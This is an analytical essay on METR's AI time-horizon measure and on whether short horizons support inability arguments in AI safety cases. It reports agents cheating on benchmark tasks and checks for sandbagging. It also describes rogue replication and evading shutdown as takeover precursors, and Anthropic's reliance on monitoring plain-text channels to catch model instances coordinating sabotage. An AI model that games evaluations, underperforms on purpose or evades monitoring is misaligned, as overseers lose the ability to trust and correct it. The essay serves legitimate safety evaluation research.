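# Time horizons as limits on long building projects run by AI agents

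## What a time horizon measures

A time horizon measures an AI agent's capability in human working time. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled human two hours. An agent is a language model plus a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions and lets it act over many steps. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure and put OpenAI's model o3 at about 110 minutes. Newer models passed that figure long ago. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's evidence in November 2026, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a horizon of about one working week for OpenAI's GPT-6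 Astra.

Much of the interest in time horizons comes from what they might imply about building projects. A building project here means making a large artefact, such as a program, a research tool or a trained model, through many steps that depend on one another. For example, building a compiler, which translates source code into instructions for a processor, involves writing a parser that reads the code, a stage that checks it, a stage that generates the instructions, and many tests. A careless decision in the parser may cause a wrong instruction that only shows up weeks later. The project length is the time a skilled human would need to complete the whole project. A serious compiler would take months, whereas no task in the suite METR used until 2026 exceeds 30 hours.

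An inability argument holds that a system is safe in some respect because it lacks the capability to cause the harm in question. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, list it among four kinds of argument that a developer can use in a safety case, a structured rationale that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The other three appeal to control measures, the system's trustworthiness, and the judgement of credible AI advisers. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases would rely on inability, typically by claiming that a system stays below a list of capability thresholds, and that such arguments would become less central as systems crossed those thresholds. A short time horizon could support an inability argument when the agent can manage only hours of work and the harmful project takes months, but this depends on what those hours measure.

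### Timing people, then running agents

METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks in the same computer environment that the agents will use. These professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average, and they earn bonuses for succeeding and for beating one another's times. METR's own staff timed the tasks that last only seconds. For the 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues collected more than 800 attempts, totaling about 2,529 hours of work.

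A task's length is the geometric mean of the times people took in successful attempts, which keeps one very slow participant from dominating the figure. Where METR has no usable human time, someone estimates the length, as happened for only 21 of the 169 tasks in the original paper. When METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks in January, 31 of them were at least eight hours long. METR had human times for only five of those 31, so the lengths of the tasks closest in size to a building project are mostly estimates.

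Dropping the failed attempts also makes the longer tasks look shorter than they are, because often fewer than half of the human attempts at them succeed. Kwa and colleagues also ran the procedure on the participants themselves, as if they were agents, and got a human time horizon of about an hour and a half, although METR was paying them for up to eight hours per task. They consider this artificially low, because the payment scheme made it sensible to guess or give up early and move on. That seems plausible, but the result is still a reminder that a horizon of X hours does not mean "as good as a human with X hours".

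A more basic worry is that time may be a poor measure of difficulty. In AXRP's podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Daniel Filan pointed out that multiplying 67 by 34 by hand takes a couple of minutes, and so does solving an easy differential equation, though fewer people can solve the equation. Timing only the people who can do a task hides this difference. Rein, who works at METR, replied that METR wants to leave expertise out because models already answer questions that few people can, yet still fail at mundane tasks with many steps. He suggested that time may track something closer to the number of actions a task needs, but called this speculative.

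Next, agents attempt the same tasks, about eight times each in the original study, and every attempt counts as a pass or a failure. For tasks with a continuous score, METR sets a passing threshold that represents human performance. In the eight-hour research tasks, for example, the agent has to match the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

### The fitted curve

For each agent METR then fits a logistic curve of success against the logarithm of human time. It can be written as

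p(T) = 1 / (1 + (T/h)^b)

- T is the length of a task in human working time.
- p(T) is the predicted probability that the agent completes a task of that length.
- h is the 50% time horizon, in the same unit as T.
- b is the slope, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

The fit finds the values of h and b that make the agent's observed passes and failures most likely. Tasks come in families of similar problems, and METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size so that large families don't dominate the fit.

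When T equals h, the predicted probability of success is one half, whatever the slope. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 0.8, which is h × (1/4)^(1/b). If h is two hours and b is 1, the 80% horizon is 30 minutes and the predicted success rate on an eight-hour task is 20%. With this slope, every doubling of task length halves the odds of success. These values are realistic. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a b between roughly 0.8 and 1.

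The logistic curve has only two parameters, so results on short tasks affect its fit to long ones. METR's modelling note of March 2026 shows this by altering the data for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, so that it passed every attempt on tasks shorter than 15 minutes. Although this improved the model's results, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Without the occasional failure on an easy task, the fitted curve was steeper and reached 50% at a shorter task length, while the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. Some other curves predict held-out results about as well as the logistic one, and *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposes an alternative that matters mainly for long tasks.

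Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, give a clear definition of a time horizon in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). They start with a fixed distribution of tasks. An agent's success curve gives its average probability of success on tasks from that distribution that take a human time t, and they assume that this probability always falls as t grows. The q-time horizon is the t at which the curve equals q. A horizon therefore depends on both the agent and the distribution of tasks, so the same agent can have a different horizon on a different pool of tasks.

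They also found that multiplying the time a task takes humans by a given factor does not always make it harder by the same amount. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, tasks in METR's suite barely get harder for AI systems as they get longer. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

### The tasks, and what a scoring program can check

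The original study drew its 170 tasks from three suites.

| Suite | Tasks used | Human time per task | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Pick the file most likely to contain a password |
| HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation (9 minutes) |
| RE-Bench (Research Engineering Bench) | 7 | 8 hours | Repair a language model with scrambled embeddings, its internal codes for words |

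METR wrote the SWAA questions because even the easiest HCAST task was too long to measure the abilities of models from 2019 and 2020. Measurements of current models depend mostly on HCAST. The full HCAST benchmark has 189 tasks in 78 families, according to *Think Fast* (2026), including building a basic web server and breaking into a database through a flaw in its query handling. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, the critic Gary Marcus describes with some admiration one of the longer tasks, a payments problem in which the programmer has to match transactions that arrive out of order from different time zones and currencies, following a 3,000-word specification. The dataset lists it as taking an expert 23 hours and 37 minutes.

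In all three suites, code decides whether an attempt has passed. Whoever writes a task must therefore define a correct result in advance, in a format that a program can read, which leaves little room for open-ended work or judgements of value. Rein gave the example of creative fiction, where nobody knows how to write the checking code. His other reasons for the focus on software were that METR's main worries concern software engineering, cybersecurity and AI research, and that AI developers concentrate their own efforts there.

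Kwa and colleagues list further ways in which their tasks differ from ordinary work. The tasks involve no other agents, resources are rarely scarce, a single mistake rarely ruins the attempt, and the environment mostly changes only when the agent acts on it. The tasks also require much less background knowledge than typical work partway through a larger project. This last difference is perhaps the most important for building projects.

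Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, concludes from such differences, and from what he calls a small and biased sample of human participants, that the benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers or bring catastrophe. This goes too far. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 factors of "messiness" and found that agents did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. This supports Witkin's doubts about the level of the horizon but is evidence against extending them to the trend, at least within the range of messiness that METR could test. As for the human sample, METR estimates in its modelling note that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. That is a lot of noise for any one task, but much less of a problem for a scale that runs from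 one second to 30 hours.

### Reading the number

By January 2026, people were using METR's chart without its caveats, and Thomas Kwa, the paper's first author, wrote a note for METR about the wrong conclusions they were drawing from it.

Kwa defines an agent's time horizon as the amount of serial human labour that the agent can replace at a 50% success rate. The most common mistake is to take it for the length of time the agent can work unattended. The measure does not include the agent's own running time, so running for three days does not show that an agent has a three-day horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go where a person would iterate.

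The work measured must also be serial. METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, since a thousand people could divide them up and finish in an hour. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier repairs. Building a compiler involves some of both kinds of work, so the project's length in months is not directly comparable with a time horizon in hours.

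An agent with a five-hour horizon fails half of its attempts at five-hour tasks, so people cannot safely hand it every shorter task. Kwa notes that some work, where errors are serious and hard to spot, needs a success rate of 98% or more before automation is worthwhile. Doubling the horizon also does not double the amount of work automated. Even if the agent needs help half as often, its remaining failures will probably be more complicated and take a person longer to fix.

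The 50% is also an average over tasks with very different success rates. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5, which then had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The average is near one half largely because the agent always completes some tasks and always fails others, so another attempt helps only with the mixed third.

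A time horizon measures task length by how long the work would take a newcomer to the project. Kwa and colleagues gave a handful of real issues from one of METR's own code repositories to outside contractors and compared their times with those of the code's maintainers. The contractors took 5 to 18 times longer; one repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The agents' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times but lower than the maintainers' times would have predicted. The experiment was very small, but METR now advises reading a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours. The same horizon would be much shorter if it were based on the times of people who know the project well.

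Time horizon estimates are also imprecise. At the time of Kwa's note, METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR obtains such intervals by redrawing task families, tasks and attempts at random and repeating the fit many times, so the width mainly reflects how few tasks there are. Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5. The enlarged suite moved the estimate to 5 hours 20 minutes and narrowed the interval to between 2 hours 50 minutes and 12 hours 9 minutes, still a factor of four. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the interval widened again for Claude Opus 4.6, to between 5 and 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. The same shortage of hard tasks led METR to call values above 16 hours unreliable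 on that suite. Comparisons between models are somewhat firmer, since a task that is hard for one tends to be hard for the others. But an argument that an agent is unable to do something needs a ceiling on what the agent can do, so it should start from the top of the interval, which for Opus 4.5 was about 20 hours on the earlier suite.

Using the horizon at 99% reliability doesn't avoid these difficulties, because that horizon is hard to measure. For the two-hour agent in the earlier example, the formula gives 73 seconds, but no data support that figure. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take around 300 highly diverse tasks in every band of length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect agent would score at most 98%, and its 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

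The meaning of a time horizon is less clear when the scale extends to months or years. The tasks behind these figures come mostly from software and research, and METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) used the same method and found very different horizons for some other kinds of work. The tasks are also self-contained, while most human work that lasts for months is collaborative. People ask what the client meant, change the plan when a colleague's part turns out differently, and get corrected by a manager. Kwa points out that a three-year horizon could mean that an agent can replace an employee on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or that it can do the whole job alone. He says there is no right answer, because the suite he was describing had no task in which the agent goes back and forth with a human.

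## The argument from a short horizon to an inability to build

Comparing an agent's horizon of a few hours with a project of many months is not enough to show that the agent cannot build the project. In its strongest form, the argument has six premises:

1. The agent's measured time horizon is h.
2. The project length is far greater than h.
3. The agent's success rate keeps falling with task length beyond the tasks tested.
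4. The agent attempts the project as one unbroken task.
5. No available scaffold or budget does much better than the one tested.
6. No much better model arrives before the next review.

If all six are true, the agent will almost certainly not complete the project before the next review.

### What each premise contributes

Premises 1 to 3 imply that a single attempt has a low chance of success. For example, METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model that OpenAI released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes. A logistic curve through those two points has a slope of about 0.8. It gives a success rate of about 16% at 20 hours and a little under 1% at 1,000 hours, or roughly six months of full-time work.

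If the measured horizon is too low, perhaps because some tasks are broken or the agent deliberately underperforms, these success rates are too low as well. But the error matters much less when the project is very long. Tripling the horizon in this example raises the predicted success rate to about 32% at 20 hours, but only to about 2% at 1,000 hours. The argument therefore has a large margin for error when the project is much longer than the horizon, and hardly any when the project takes a few days.

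The project length is also an estimate, and it is easy to set too high. Someone building a compiler can start from free components that other people have written, which may remove months of work. Several people may be able to do some of the remaining work at once, and METR's measure does not count such parallel work toward length. If only 20 hours of serial work are left, the project no longer exceeds the agent's time horizon.

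The argument assumes that success rates keep falling as tasks get longer. For a project of months, this is an extrapolation, because most of the tasks behind METR's original horizon estimates take people eight hours or less, according to its *Progress Report* (2025). If the success rate instead levelled off at 10% for everything longer than a week, someone who could pay for thirty independent attempts and tell which one had worked would very probably get a finished project.

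The premise that the agent attempts the project as one unbroken task is probably the weakest. Programmers build a compiler in parts and check it as they go. If a person or a program can divide the project into modules of an hour or two and reject the faulty ones, the horizon should be compared with the length of the longest module. The premise still holds for work that does not divide well or that nobody can check in parts. It can also hold if an outside restriction stops the agent from passing its work on.

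A horizon is also measured for a model in a particular scaffold, with a particular budget of tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and writes. If another developer writes better tools and the same model then completes tasks twice as long, the measured horizon was not the model's limit. This point overlaps with the question of dividing the project, because a scaffold can divide it.

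The last premise limits how long the developer can rely on the conclusion. If a much better model arrives early, the conclusion may still be true of the tested model, but the developer has no grounds for applying it to the new one.

If any premise is false, the argument fails, but the agent may still be unable to build the project. Even if all six premises are true, they cover only an agent that builds alone. A team that does the hardest parts itself may still finish far sooner with the agent's help.

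### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

METR's November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max probably makes the fullest published attempt to draw a conclusion about risk from a time horizon. It considers two abilities that METR sees as precursors to an AI takeover, rather than what the agent could build. The first is speeding up AI researchers more than tenfold, compared with having no AI help, or otherwise setting off very rapid, self-reinforcing improvement in AI. The second is what METR calls rogue replication, in which AI systems acquire the resources they need to run independently of people, keep those resources and evade shutdown. METR thinks takeover is unlikely if AI systems can do neither, though it allows that there may be other routes.

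METR first checked whether the model fitted the existing trend in time horizons. It then projected the trend six months ahead and compared the result with what the two threats would require. It looked ahead because both threats can arise inside a company before a model's release.

The 50% horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes (95% confidence interval 75 to 350 minutes), and the 80% horizon was about 30 minutes (9 to 80 minutes). This was a modest improvement on GPT-5, whose 80% horizon was 26 minutes, and was in line with the trend.

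METR then looked for reasons why these figures might be too low, and found that cheating and broken tasks made the most difference. An automated monitor flagged 27 of 385 attempts as possible cheating, and METR's staff confirmed 14 of them and counted them as failures. Counting those 14 as successes would have raised the horizon to about 3 hours 48 minutes. Leaving out seven faulty tasks raised it to 3 hours 28 minutes. Both changes together raised it to about 5 hours 15 minutes, and the top of the interval to 17.4 hours. METR considered even this far from concerning, and it had good reason to disqualify attempts that were plainly cheating. Still, two scoring decisions could double the estimate, so the margin between the horizon and the length of the project needs to be wide.

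METR also read 81 transcripts of the model's reasoning and found no sign of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), although it was not sure that such evidence would be visible. It tried other scaffolds and larger token budgets and found no reason to change its conclusions. It relied on some statements from OpenAI that it did not verify, including that OpenAI had not artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities and had shared every technique known to improve performance drastically. OpenAI also had to approve the report before publication, though METR writes that it did not change its conclusions in response to OpenAI's review.

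### Projects of more than 20 hours

METR also gave the agent two software projects that it estimated would each take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours. One was a program that tells the user when and where to stargaze, and the other was a text-based adventure game built to a specification. METR ran the final model twice and an earlier version three times on each project, and scored the results by hand. All ten attempts failed, as GPT-5's had. In one attempt, the newer model got notably further with the stargazing program than GPT-5 had, which METR called a partial success.

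These attempts are the closest thing in METR's report to a test of building, and they agree with the fitted curve. But ten failures don't establish much. If the true success rate at this length were 16%, all ten attempts would fail about one time in six, and at 25% they would all fail about 6% of the time. Each attempt also required the agent to complete a whole project, so the failures don't show how it would have done with one part of the adventure game at a time.

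METR's six-month projection gave a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes, and it settled on 20 hours as a ceiling. It concluded that agents at the end of that period would probably still fail more than half of their attempts at projects that take an expert longer than this. Its examples were:

- rebuilding a Flash video game by playing with the original
- setting up a service that runs a large language model and keeps working when hardware fails
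- writing an efficient program that plays ultimate tic-tac-toe perfectly
- making the stargazing program
- making the text-based adventure game

The video game and the language model service were hypothetical, while METR had versions of the other three at various stages of development. METR warned that these descriptions are loose enough to fit easier versions that take less than 20 hours. Because 80% horizons are much shorter, it expected agents to keep failing more than a fifth of their attempts at day-long tasks, such as building an expert player for a new board game.

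A success rate below 50% is very different from inability. An agent that completes a 20-hour project in three attempts out of ten could be very useful to someone who can try again. METR's forecast is therefore much more relevant to whether people could leave agents unsupervised than to whether anyone could get the adventure game built.

### Why METR treated the benchmark as an upper bound

METR assumed that agents would do roughly no better in real work than on its benchmark. Agents had improved fairly smoothly, and in practice they rarely performed as well as their benchmark results suggested. Agents that could solve many difficult hour-long coding problems also made catastrophic mistakes when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. In early 2025, when the best horizons were already about an hour, METR's trial with experienced open-source developers found little or no productivity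 gain from AI, even on short tasks.

A similar gap exists within software. METR has found that agents score substantially lower when graders judge the work as a whole instead of relying on an automatic check. A program can pass its tests and still be unacceptable to its maintainers.

OpenAI's internal estimates, published in *Research acceleration* (2026), also show lower success rates on longer tasks. In October 2026, its agents succeeded at an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March. Success also varied widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

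In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks that agents can complete, and that the gap is growing. OpenAI's figures imply a 50% horizon of perhaps three hours, compared with about a working week for GPT-6 Astra on benchmark tasks. But some of this difference may arise because the two estimates count different people's hours. In METR's experiment with its own code, newcomers took at least five times as long as maintainers, so if OpenAI is counting the hours its own researchers would need, three of those hours might correspond to fifteen or more on METR's scale.

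METR's assumption seems reasonable for an agent working alone in unfamiliar and messy conditions, but it is less convincing as a limit on what people can get out of a model. Someone who badly wants one program can write tools and tests for that program, whereas METR's main results come from a default scaffold that has to work for every task.

### From unreliable agents to low risk

METR's case against a tenfold speed-up depends on how long people spend checking the agent's work. METR estimated that, at least in some areas, reviewing, correcting and understanding an agent's code in detail takes more than a tenth of the time a person would need to write it. People who check everything in those areas can't work ten times faster, however quick the agent is. If checking takes a fifth of the original time, they can work at most five times faster. To get past ten, researchers would have to hand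 over nearly all engineering with minimal oversight. METR did not expect them to do this with agents that would fail more than a fifth of day-long benchmark tasks and probably do worse in practice.

Replication would require agents to acquire and defend resources while law enforcement and fraud-prevention teams tried to stop them. METR expected this to require much more complex operations and much greater reliability than its tasks do. For this reason, and because of the gap between benchmarks and real work, it judged this threat very unlikely. Overall, it concluded that the risk of takeover by OpenAI's agents over the next six months was very low if they stayed on trend. It did not rule out an unexpected breakthrough, or agents sabotaging work at AI companies or other institutions that rely heavily on them.

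These conclusions are related to a claim about building projects but distinct from it. If a company had built a compiler in early 2026 by giving agents small modules and running thousands of tests on the results, this would not have contradicted METR. People would have planned the modules and written the tests, and METR argued that this sort of human work limits the speed-up. An agent that cannot make researchers ten times faster might still be able to build one particular dangerous program. The only reason METR's report gives to doubt this is the low success rate on unbroken projects.

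### Task length in developers' own risk cases

Neither METR's report nor Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), the closest case from a developer, contains the exact six-premise argument about a building project. Other developers may have made it. OpenAI stated in its system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that the model "does not reach High capability on AI self-improvement", which is a conclusion about research, not building.

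In its report, which mainly concerns Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic argued that the model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe through sabotage, partly because it has a limited ability to carry out complex long-term plans. Anthropic argued, for example, that to replicate and survive on its own, the model would need more "longer-term agency" in software than the company had observed in it.

The evidence for this limit was mostly the opinion of Anthropic's staff. Opus 4.6 had come close to the maximum score on most of the company's automated evaluations, so they could no longer show much about what it couldn't do. Anthropic instead surveyed 16 members of its technical staff and reported that none believed three months of work on scaffolds and tools could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher. They said it could not manage a week-long task with the usual ambiguities by itself.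 It also had trouble keeping track of large codebases and revising its plans when it learned something new.

One result in the same report counts against the premise that no available scaffold does much better than the one tested. Anthropic measured how much the model could speed up a piece of low-level code, and treated a 300-fold speed-up as equivalent to 40 hours of expert work. Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speed-up with a novel scaffold. Its speed-up in the standard setup was less than half that, which is below the 40-hour mark. Anthropic took this as a sign that current tools were partly responsible for the model's limits, and wrote that it was in a "gray zone" where it could not cleanly rule out the capability.

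Anthropic also gave a reason why the model might have to carry out a harmful plan in one piece. It qualified its point about replication by noting that the limit applies especially when instances of the model do not share a detailed plan. Instances that shared one inside Anthropic would risk detection, because they would have to use plain-text channels that staff and automated monitors watch. The premise that the plan must be one unbroken task therefore depends on monitoring, and the model might well be able to divide the work if nobody were watching. Anthropic acknowledged that it had no comparable monitoring for sabotage among outside users. The reasoning also does not apply to a person who openly divides a project among several agents.

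In May, METR reviewed the section of Anthropic's report on automated research and agreed that the risk was very low, but found the evidence inadequate to establish this (*Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026). Much of the problem was with the staff survey. The lowest probability that staff could choose was "less than 50%", which could mean anything from zero to nearly one half. Five of the 16 respondents had first given a different answer, and Anthropic had contacted them to clarify. One of the five never directly answered that the model fell short.

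METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion partly because of its own evaluations and partly because months of public use had produced no credible report of the model automating research in a dangerous field. METR's time horizon estimates also informed its impression of the model's capabilities, but by then they were weak evidence for an upper limit. The interval that Lee reported for Opus 4.6 extended beyond a working week, so the horizon alone was not enough to confirm the staff's impression that the model could not do week-long tasks.

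METR's more important objection was that AI could speed up research dramatically without automating all of it, for example by doing the engineering, running the experiments and analysing the results while people only set the direction. There are now some signs of this. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report described its research as significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast.

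In November METR published the results of a longer investigation at Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI but stressed how uncertain this was, and Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who reads the findings as showing that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

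A twofold speed-up is far below the tenfold speed-up that METR had considered a year earlier. But Anthropic's staff told METR that the gains came mainly from AI assisting researchers, and less from fully autonomous work. Evidence that an agent fails at long projects when working alone would not have ruled out this kind of speed-up.

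## Predicting success on projects longer than any task tested

Until METR's update of November 2026, its suite had no task longer than 30 hours. Estimating the success rate on a longer project requires choosing a curve that fits the results on shorter tasks and extending it. The premise that success keeps falling beyond the tested range depends on that choice, but the choice affects how far success is predicted to fall more than whether it falls.

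### Survival curves and Ord's half-life

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail. A survival curve gives the probability that something has not failed by a given time. The hazard rate is the chance that it fails in the next stretch of time, given that it has lasted so far. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, applied both to METR's data in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* He measures time by how long a task takes a human, and an agent survives a ten-hour task if it completes it.

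Ord started with the simplest case, a hazard rate that never changes:

p(T) = 2^(−T/h)

As before, T is the length of the task and h is the 50% horizon, which now works like a half-life. Each additional stretch of length h halves the chance of success, and doubling a task's length squares that chance. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work and a 50% chance of completing Tuesday's has a 25% chance of completing both. This is how Ord explains why an agent that can manage an eight-hour task can't manage a 16-hour one by doing two eight-hour tasks in a row.

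A constant hazard would arise if a task consisted of many steps, each with the same independent chance of going wrong, and one bad step ruined the attempt. The predicted chance of success would then be the same whether an hour's work was treated as one task or as six ten-minute tasks. A constant hazard would also suggest that agents are poor at recovering from their own mistakes. Ord offered it as a rough regularity that needed formal testing. He judged that it fitted about as well as METR's logistic curve, with one parameter instead of two. It implies an 80% horizon about 0.32 times as long as the 50% horizon, whereas Kwa and colleagues measured a ratio of 0.25 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model.

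The human participants did not fit a constant hazard as well. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard would predict about 6% success at 12 hours, but their success rate was still above 20%. Ord thought that people might be better at repairing earlier errors. Another possible explanation he gave is that the human curve pools people of different abilities, and the average of several exponential curves falls more slowly than an exponential.

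### A hazard rate that declines

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which lets the hazard rate change as the task goes on:

p(T) = exp(−ln 2 · (T/h)^k)

The hazard is constant when k is 1, as in Ord's model, and rises when k is above 1, as it does for a car part that wears out. When k is below 1, the hazard falls, so an attempt that has survived a long time is less likely to fail in the next hour than it was at the start. With a k of 0.7, the hazard drops by about a fifth whenever the time survived doubles.

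Hamilton drew on cancer biology. A blue whale has about a thousand times as many cells as a person and lives longer, yet it does not get cancer a thousand times as often, probably because large animals evolved better ways of correcting errors. He wanted to know whether larger AI models had also become better at correcting errors.

He fitted both the Weibull and the logistic curve to each agent's results and compared them by the Bayesian Information Criterion, a score that improves with a closer fit and worsens with extra parameters. Both curves have two parameters, so any difference in their scores came from the fit. He then checked the results with a hierarchical Bayesian model, which estimates the agents together as related cases.

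The value of k was below 1 for every model and for the human participants. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the frontier models and about 0.37 for the humans. Larger and newer models had much lower hazard rates overall, but k did not correlate with model size. So better models seem to fail less often at every stage of a task without getting any closer to the human pattern, in which someone who gets through the first few minutes rarely fails later. Hamilton warns against reading too much into this, because the data are limited and his two parameters are correlated.

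The Weibull curve fit the data better for seven AI models and the logistic curve for another seven. The logistic fit slightly better in the hierarchical model.

Ord changed his mind within two weeks because k was significantly below 1 for every model, as he explains in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A better fit alone would not have convinced him, since a Weibull curve includes the constant hazard as a special case and so always fits at least as well. He was still puzzled by Claude Opus 4.5, which had an excellent 50% horizon but an ordinary 80% horizon. A human-like k would produce that pattern, yet the model's estimated k was much like that of the other agents. He suspects the mismatch is due to noise.

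### A month of work and a 12-hour horizon

Suppose a project would take a skilled person 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, and an agent has a 50% horizon of 12 hours, roughly METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. The percentages for this example come from the three formulas, with k set to 0.7 in the Weibull curve and the slope b set to 1 in METR's logistic curve. Ord, Hamilton and METR did not work through this example themselves.

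| Human time | Constant hazard | Weibull (k = 0.7) | Logistic (b = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 84% | 77% | 80% |
| 6 hours | 71% | 65% | 67% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 30 hours | 18% | 27% | 29% |
| 160 hours | 0.01% | 1.4% | 7% |

The curves stay within a few percentage points of one another up to 12 hours. At 30 hours, the upper limit of the old suite, the constant-hazard curve has started to fall below the others, but the Weibull and logistic curves are still only two points apart. Distinguishing a 27% success rate from a 29% one with any confidence would require more than 2,000 independent tasks of that length, and METR's suite had 228 tasks of all lengths. At 160 hours, the highest predicted success rate is about 700 times the lowest.

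The curves separate because each lowers the chance of success differently as a project gets longer. Under a constant hazard, every additional 12 hours halves the chance of success, and 160 hours contains more than 13 such stretches. Under the logistic curve, each doubling of the project's length halves the odds of success, and going from 12 hours to 160 takes fewer than four doublings. The Weibull curve falls between them, halving the chance of success about six times by 160 hours. An agent that has worked for 160 hours without failing has about a 6% chance of failing in the next hour under the constant hazard, 2% under the Weibull curve and 0.6% under the logistic. Near the 12-hour mark, these rates are all between 4% and 6%, so results on the tested tasks do little to distinguish the curves.

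The choice of curve matters a great deal for an inability argument. To show that the agent had less than a 1% chance of completing a project in one attempt, a developer would need the project to be longer than about 80 hours under a constant hazard, 180 hours under the Weibull curve, or 1,200 hours (more than seven months of work) under the logistic. Without evidence against the logistic curve, the cautious choice is to use it.

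The prediction would still be uncertain if we knew which type of curve to use. Within Hamilton's range for frontier models, the 160-hour project's chance of success is nearly 4% if k is 0.6 and less than 0.1% if k is 0.9. The logistic prediction also depends on the slope. The 50% and 80% horizons for Opus 4.6 in METR's March 2026 modelling note imply a slope of about 0.6, which raises the prediction from 7% to about 18%.

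That slope is rather fragile. On METR's altered results, in which Opus 4.6 passes every task under 15 minutes, the same calculation gives only about 6%. An agent that stopped failing these short tasks would therefore look about a third as likely to finish a month-long project. This drop is not credible as a claim about agents, because it is a by-product of the two-parameter fit.

The measured horizon is also uncertain. Even at 66 hours, the top of the interval that Lee reported for Opus 4.6, the three curves give the project only a 19%, 28% or 29% chance of success.

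### Whether the data favour one curve

To compare the alternatives, METR left out one family of similar tasks at a time for each model, fitted each curve to the rest, and checked its predictions for the missing family. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model predicted best, but the Weibull curve and most other versions of the logistic did about equally well.

This is a sensible way to choose a curve for tasks of ordinary length, but every family that METR left out was within the tested range. METR says in a footnote to the March note that the right-hand tail of the curve "is not meaningfully constrained", because the suite has no very long tasks. Hamilton also recommends being agnostic about longer tasks until there are data on them, although he finds the Weibull curve the more natural account of how agents fail.

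Errors in the estimated task lengths make predictions for long projects even less certain. METR estimates that 80% of its staff's estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length, and the tasks with the longest estimates are more likely to be overestimated than underestimated. One rough correction lowers Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. With that horizon, the logistic prediction for the 160-hour project falls only from 7% to about 5%, but the constant-hazard prediction falls from one in 10,000 to about one in two million. METR stresses how uncertain the correction is and cannot rule out that no adjustment is needed.

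METR's November update should help because it added tasks estimated to take people far longer than any in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Longer horizons also shrink the disagreement for any fixed project. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon is about 40 hours, as Faisal's working week implies, the three curves give a 160-hour project chances of 6%, 16% and 20%, so the highest is about three times the lowest instead of 700 times. The 700-fold gap returns for a project of about 530 hours. The disagreement depends on the ratio of project length to horizon, so it will persist for projects much longer than the tasks METR can build.

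### Mixtures of easy and impossible tasks

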